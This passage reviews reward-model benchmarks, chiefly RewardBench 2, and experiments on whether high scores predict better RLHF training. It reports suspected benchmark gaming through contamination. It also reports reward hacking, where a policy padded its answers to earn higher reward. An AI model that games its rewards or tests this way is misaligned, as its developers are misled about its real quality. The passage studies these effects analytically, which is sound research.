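The 40M model's score fell by about 21 questions, while the others' fell by between seven and nine. It also fell below its closest sibling, which it had beaten on the original questions. This is decent evidence that the 40M model relied on JudgeBench's template, but it doesn't show how that happened. The training data might have included the test questions or other material in the same format, and either could have happened by accident. Wang wrote that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the tests and admitted that his probe was imperfect.

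The probe also gives little information about the 84.1 score on RewardBench 2. The model with that score dropped no more than the older models did. Ai2 had published RewardBench 2 only about a month earlier, and Skywork had already run experiments on 16 million of its own preference pairs before the benchmark came out. Wang's general point applies more strongly to models trained since then, because their developers have had the prompts and answers from the start.

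He worried more about incentives. Developers who publish their training data expose themselves to checks like this one, while those who publish only the finished model can climb the leaderboard with little risk. He compared this to the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and honest sellers leave. For now, he proposed that leaderboards label each model as open-source, open-weight or closed. In the long run, he wanted tests with secret data, or a standard trial in which each reward model trains the same language model, though he conceded that such a trial would be expensive.

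Wang had also complained that Skywork offered no evidence from actual training. A later revision of Skywork's paper supplies some. Liu and colleagues used four of their reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the results over four chat tests:

| Reward model used for training | RewardBench 2 | Llama's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 71.8 | 31.6 |
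| First series, Gemma 2 27B, cleaned data | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 38.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 40.9 |

Before this stage, Llama averaged 33.2, and Meta's own chat version averaged 40.2. The order matches the RewardBench 2 ranking, and training Qwen2.5 7B produced the same order. However, the second and third reward models led to quite different results despite having almost equal scores.

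The revision also reports that the leading 8-billion-parameter model agreed with human judgments 81.2% of the time on a private test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. A stricter search for shared text, covering answers as well as prompts, found no real contamination. These results make it hard to attribute the V2 series' scores to leaked tests. But they come from Skywork itself, and the training and human-agreement results leave out the 40M model, which did badly in Wang's probe.

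### Scores in 2026

Scores have since passed 90, with *Open Rubric System* (February 2026) reporting 90.7 for a judge built on the language model Qwen3-235B. The judge identifies how two answers differ, writes criteria that fit those differences, and compares the answers in both orders. It accepts a preference only if both orders give the same result. The language model needs no extra training. When the judge rated each answer separately, as an ordinary reward model does, it scored 86.1, about level with Skywork's 40M model. Much of its lead therefore comes from comparing two answers side by side.

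Parts of RewardBench 2 are already saturated. The 40M model scored 99.2 on Focus and 97.3 on Safety. Precise Instruction Following still separates systems well. *Open Rubric System* scored only 26.9 on it with an 8-billion-parameter judge, despite scoring 92.9 on Math. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which also has a judge apply written criteria, scored 81.9 on Precise Instruction Following but only 72.4 on Safety.

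The *RewardBench 2* entry in a Stanford measurement database covers 188 models and marks the test as not saturated. That description fits most reward models, but the best systems are less than ten points from a perfect score, and labeling errors may account for part of that gap. The general-purpose judges in the 2026 revision's table are all from 2025, so newer ones could well score higher.

Ai2 kept the leaderboard going after the launch. Malik added PGRM, a model from Databricks, in 2025, according to the file history of Ai2's *reward-bench*, and Ai2's collection page *Reward Bench* listed the leaderboard as running in early 2026. Researchers also still use the test, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) includes it among five benchmarks.

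Many newer scores come from researchers' own runs, which follow varying rules. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because that category doesn't fit a judge that picks one winner, and sets aside another 500 prompts for developing its method. Its averages cover only the remaining 1,263 prompts, so they can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's.

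## Experiments on whether a high score yields a better language model

Several teams have used reward models with known scores to train or steer language models, then measured the quality of the answers. In best-of-N sampling, higher-scoring reward models usually picked better answers. In RLHF, reward models with very low scores usually had bad results, but score differences among good reward models predicted little about the quality of the answers. Some of the highest scorers did worse than models ranked far below them.

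### A vote on nine trained models

In September 2024, a team at UC Berkeley had the public judge language models trained with different reward models. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took nine popular reward models that did well on the first RewardBench and used each one to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The team paired the top-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with an answer picked at random from the ranking, as the rejected one. They then trained on these pairs with DPO rather than PPO.

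The team put the nine models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, along with some Llama models that hadn't had the extra training. Over six days it collected 12,190 votes and converted them into ratings. The original Llama 3.1 8B was rated 1178. The best of the nine, trained with Athene-RM-70B, was rated 1216, which means voters would prefer it to the original Llama about 55% of the time. The model trained with ArmoRM, which scored 90.8 on RewardBench, was rated 1189. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model and Skywork's two models had scored higher on RewardBench, between 92.0 and 93.8, but the models trained with them were rated only 1172 to 1176, no better than the original Llama.

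Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between these top models' RewardBench scores and the ratings, but this is weak evidence that high scores do harm. With nine data points, a correlation of 0.67 or stronger, positive or negative, occurs by chance about one time in twenty. The ratings also had margins of error of about ten points, and the team tested only one language model and one training method. It is safer to conclude that three leading reward models gave Llama no measurable benefit. Four of the authors had helped build the two Athene reward models, which took first and second place, though voters couldn't see which model had written which answer.

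The same paper introduces a rival benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, plus 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each that a program can mark as right or wrong. The team compared dozens of combinations of measure and subject area with the nine ratings. Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings best, and the team reports a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the ratings. With only nine models, the margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation would probably also be lower on new reward models, because the team compared so many measures on the same nine.

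A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. If so, a low score in one domain deserves attention even if it has little effect on the average.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

Ai2 ran larger experiments with RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 language model that had not undergone preference training, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests. The tests cover math, coding, factual recall, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the team graded only the answer that the reward model scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87.

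Of the domains, Factuality best predicted the average result. Math scores predicted results in math and coding. Focus and Ties had weaker correlations, and the team's explanation is that none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

This result depends partly on the choice of language model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but more of these models' 16 answers were already correct, which left less room for a reward model to improve the results. If 15 of 16 answers are right, a random pick succeeds 94% of the time, and a perfect reward model can add only six points. With the stronger models, even the results on the seven tests stopped correlating with one another. The 0.87 therefore comes from a setting that the team chose because it separates reward models well. A developer with a stronger language model should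 expect to gain less from a higher-scoring reward model.

### Training with PPO

For the second test, Ai2 trained the same Tülu model with PPO, using 17 of its own reward models. Before training, Tülu averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Ai2's DPO version, trained on the same preference data as many of these reward models, averaged 60.3. These are eight of the 17 runs:

| Base of the reward model | Its training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
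|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu | Tülu, labels reversed | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu | Tülu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the 17 reward models were built on Tülu and trained on data that included Tülu's. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score of the nine. Above a fairly modest level of accuracy, a higher reward model score made no visible difference to the policy's performance.

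The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling. With PPO, they raised Tülu's score from 54.1 to at most 56.4. Malik and colleagues attribute this limited gain to lineage, because the reward model and the policy came from different fine-tuned models. Those two models are still fairly closely related, since Ai2 and Meta both started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The gap remained when the team repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

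A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts lowered performance less. Two reward models were built on Tülu but trained only on Skywork's data, while the PPO runs used prompts from Tülu's data. The policies trained with these reward models scored 57.0 and 58.5.

A rough calculation from the published figures gives a correlation of about 0.72 between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results across all 17 runs. Without the three reward models trained on reversed labels, the correlation is about −0.72. For best-of-16 sampling, the same 14 reward models still give a positive correlation, about 0.66. Among the nine well-matched models, there is almost no relationship between score and PPO result, so the negative figure mostly reflects the lineage and prompt mismatches.

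Scores on the first RewardBench predicted the PPO results no better. The three Llama-based reward models also scored highest on that version, between 88.6 and 89.3, while the reward model used for the best PPO run scored 76.2. Scores on RM-Bench and PPE followed much the same pattern.

Reward model errors may do more harm in PPO than in best-of-N sampling because PPO changes the policy. As the policy moves toward answers that score well, it can start producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

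It is unclear how general the lineage effect is. Ai2 tested a single policy, and only with reward models that split text into tokens the same way as Tülu, which ruled out Qwen and Gemma. However, in Skywork's training experiment, a reward model built on Qwen3 4B improved Llama 3.1 8B. A different lineage is therefore a risk to test for, though some combinations work well.

Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to apply a high-scoring reward model's training data and settings to the model they plan to train, instead of downloading the finished reward model. They consider it reasonable to choose a finished reward model by its score for best-of-N sampling.

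### What accuracy leaves out

Even when the models and prompts match, accuracy ignores how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a policy writes a good, a fair and a poor answer to the same prompt. One reward model gives them 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have 100% accuracy.

PPO and similar algorithms make an answer more likely when its reward is above the policy's average for that prompt, and less likely when it is below. The good answer is 1 point above average with the first reward model but only 0.01 above with the second, so the push toward it is a hundred times weaker. In 2025, Noam Razin and colleagues showed that training slows down when rewards vary this little across a policy's answers. Developers can partly correct for this by rescaling the rewards. But if they use one scale for a whole batch of prompts, the policy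 still learns very little from prompts whose answers get nearly equal rewards.

Accuracy also counts every ranking error the same. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues at Princeton, with Razin among them, divide errors into harmful, harmless and helpful ones. Take a prompt on which the policy's answers have an average reward of 5, and two pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly:

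| | Reward of the chosen answer | Reward of the rejected answer | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 3 | 4 | Both answers become rarer |
| Second pair | 6 | 8 | The rejected answer gains most |

The first error is usually harmless, because both answers are below average and the policy moves away from them. The second trains the policy to write the worse answer. An error about an answer the policy almost never writes also matters little.

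Less intuitively, errors in the reward can also help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and the rest had −1. The policy initially gave the mediocre answer half the time and the best one only 5 to 15% of the time. Trained on the true rewards, it first settled on the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. Trained with that answer's reward incorrectly set to −1, it went straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long, though only for a simplified policy with a single prompt.

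They used this theory to define harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models and a simpler algorithm related to PPO, and measured the improvement with ArmoRM. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

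Those figures use accuracy on the training prompts. When the team measured accuracy on RewardBench 2's prompts instead, the correlation with improvement was negative. The team left out Ties and had ArmoRM relabel the answers, so these were not official RewardBench 2 scores. Among the reward models tested, the one with the lowest official score also improved one policy, Llama 3.2 3B, more than the one with the highest. After training with Skywork's leading 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 84.1, the policy's answers beat those of the untrained version 67.7% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. After training with RM-Gemma-2B, which scored 30.6, they won 76.9% of the time.

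The choice of judge affects such comparisons. When ArmoRM was used to measure how much the smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved, RM-Gemma-2B ranked third of 13 reward models. When Skywork's leading model was the judge, RM-Gemma-2B ranked second to last, while several of Skywork's other reward models did best.

The policy, meaning the language model being trained, can matter even more, so a single score cannot show how well a reward model will work for every policy. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, which scored 39.0 on RewardBench 2, improved OLMo-2-1B more than any of the other 12 reward models did, as measured by ArmoRM. But when Llama 3.2 1B was trained with it, the model's answers beat those of the untrained version less than 1% of the time.

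Shang and colleagues recommend testing reward models on prompts close to the training prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), by Ma, Gao and colleagues, offers some support for this. It tests whether reward models can recognize what an individual user wants. The researchers report that scores on this benchmark track the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO better than scores on earlier benchmarks do, when the researchers judge those results by similar personal criteria.

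### Similar scores, different policies

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used the first RewardBench to choose a reward model for RLHF. In their experience, reward models with low scores usually produced poorly aligned policies, but the one with the highest score didn't always produce the best policy. They trained reward models of different sizes from Qwen2.5 chat models. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 92.0, and the largest, with 72 billion, scored 95.2.

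The team used these reward models to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy and tested it on ArenaHard, a chat test that a language model grades. The policy trained with the largest reward model scored best after a correction for length and formatting. The policy trained with the smallest one scored much higher without the correction than with it, because it had learned to write longer answers. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher rewards without giving better answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model, and the policy did about 3 points better on a hard math competition.

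In this experiment, the highest-scoring reward model was also the best one to train with. But most good models score above 90, so a three-point gap is little indication that one of them rewards padding. The gap looks larger when measured in errors, since the largest model made about 40% fewer errors than the smallest.

Wang and colleagues also found that unfamiliar prompts could make training unstable or cause it to collapse, so they used only prompts from the reward model's own training data. Their finding fits with the prompt mismatch in Ai2's runs.

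Generative judges can have the same problem. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on RewardBench 2, PPE's human votes and HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The judges scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2, and were also less than a point apart on the other two tests. The RewardBench 2 scores are much higher than leaderboard scores would be, because the team left out Ties and split each remaining prompt into three pairs.

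Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each served as the judge in a training run of Qwen3-8B, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of chat, science, coding and instruction following, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

Lai and colleagues think the reason is that RRM-32B often picked the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The judge picks the better answer, which is more sympathetic, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

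Across all the judges in the study, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policies' results after RLHF at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, with RewardBench 2 at 0.38. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also right, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96.

The contrast is probably overstated. The study covers only seven judges, two of which had been trained to give matching reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. RRM-32B's collapse also has a large effect on the figures. Without it, the published results for the other six judges give a correlation of about 0.66 for ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 and 0.81 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasons still seems to help, but six judges are too few to say by how much.
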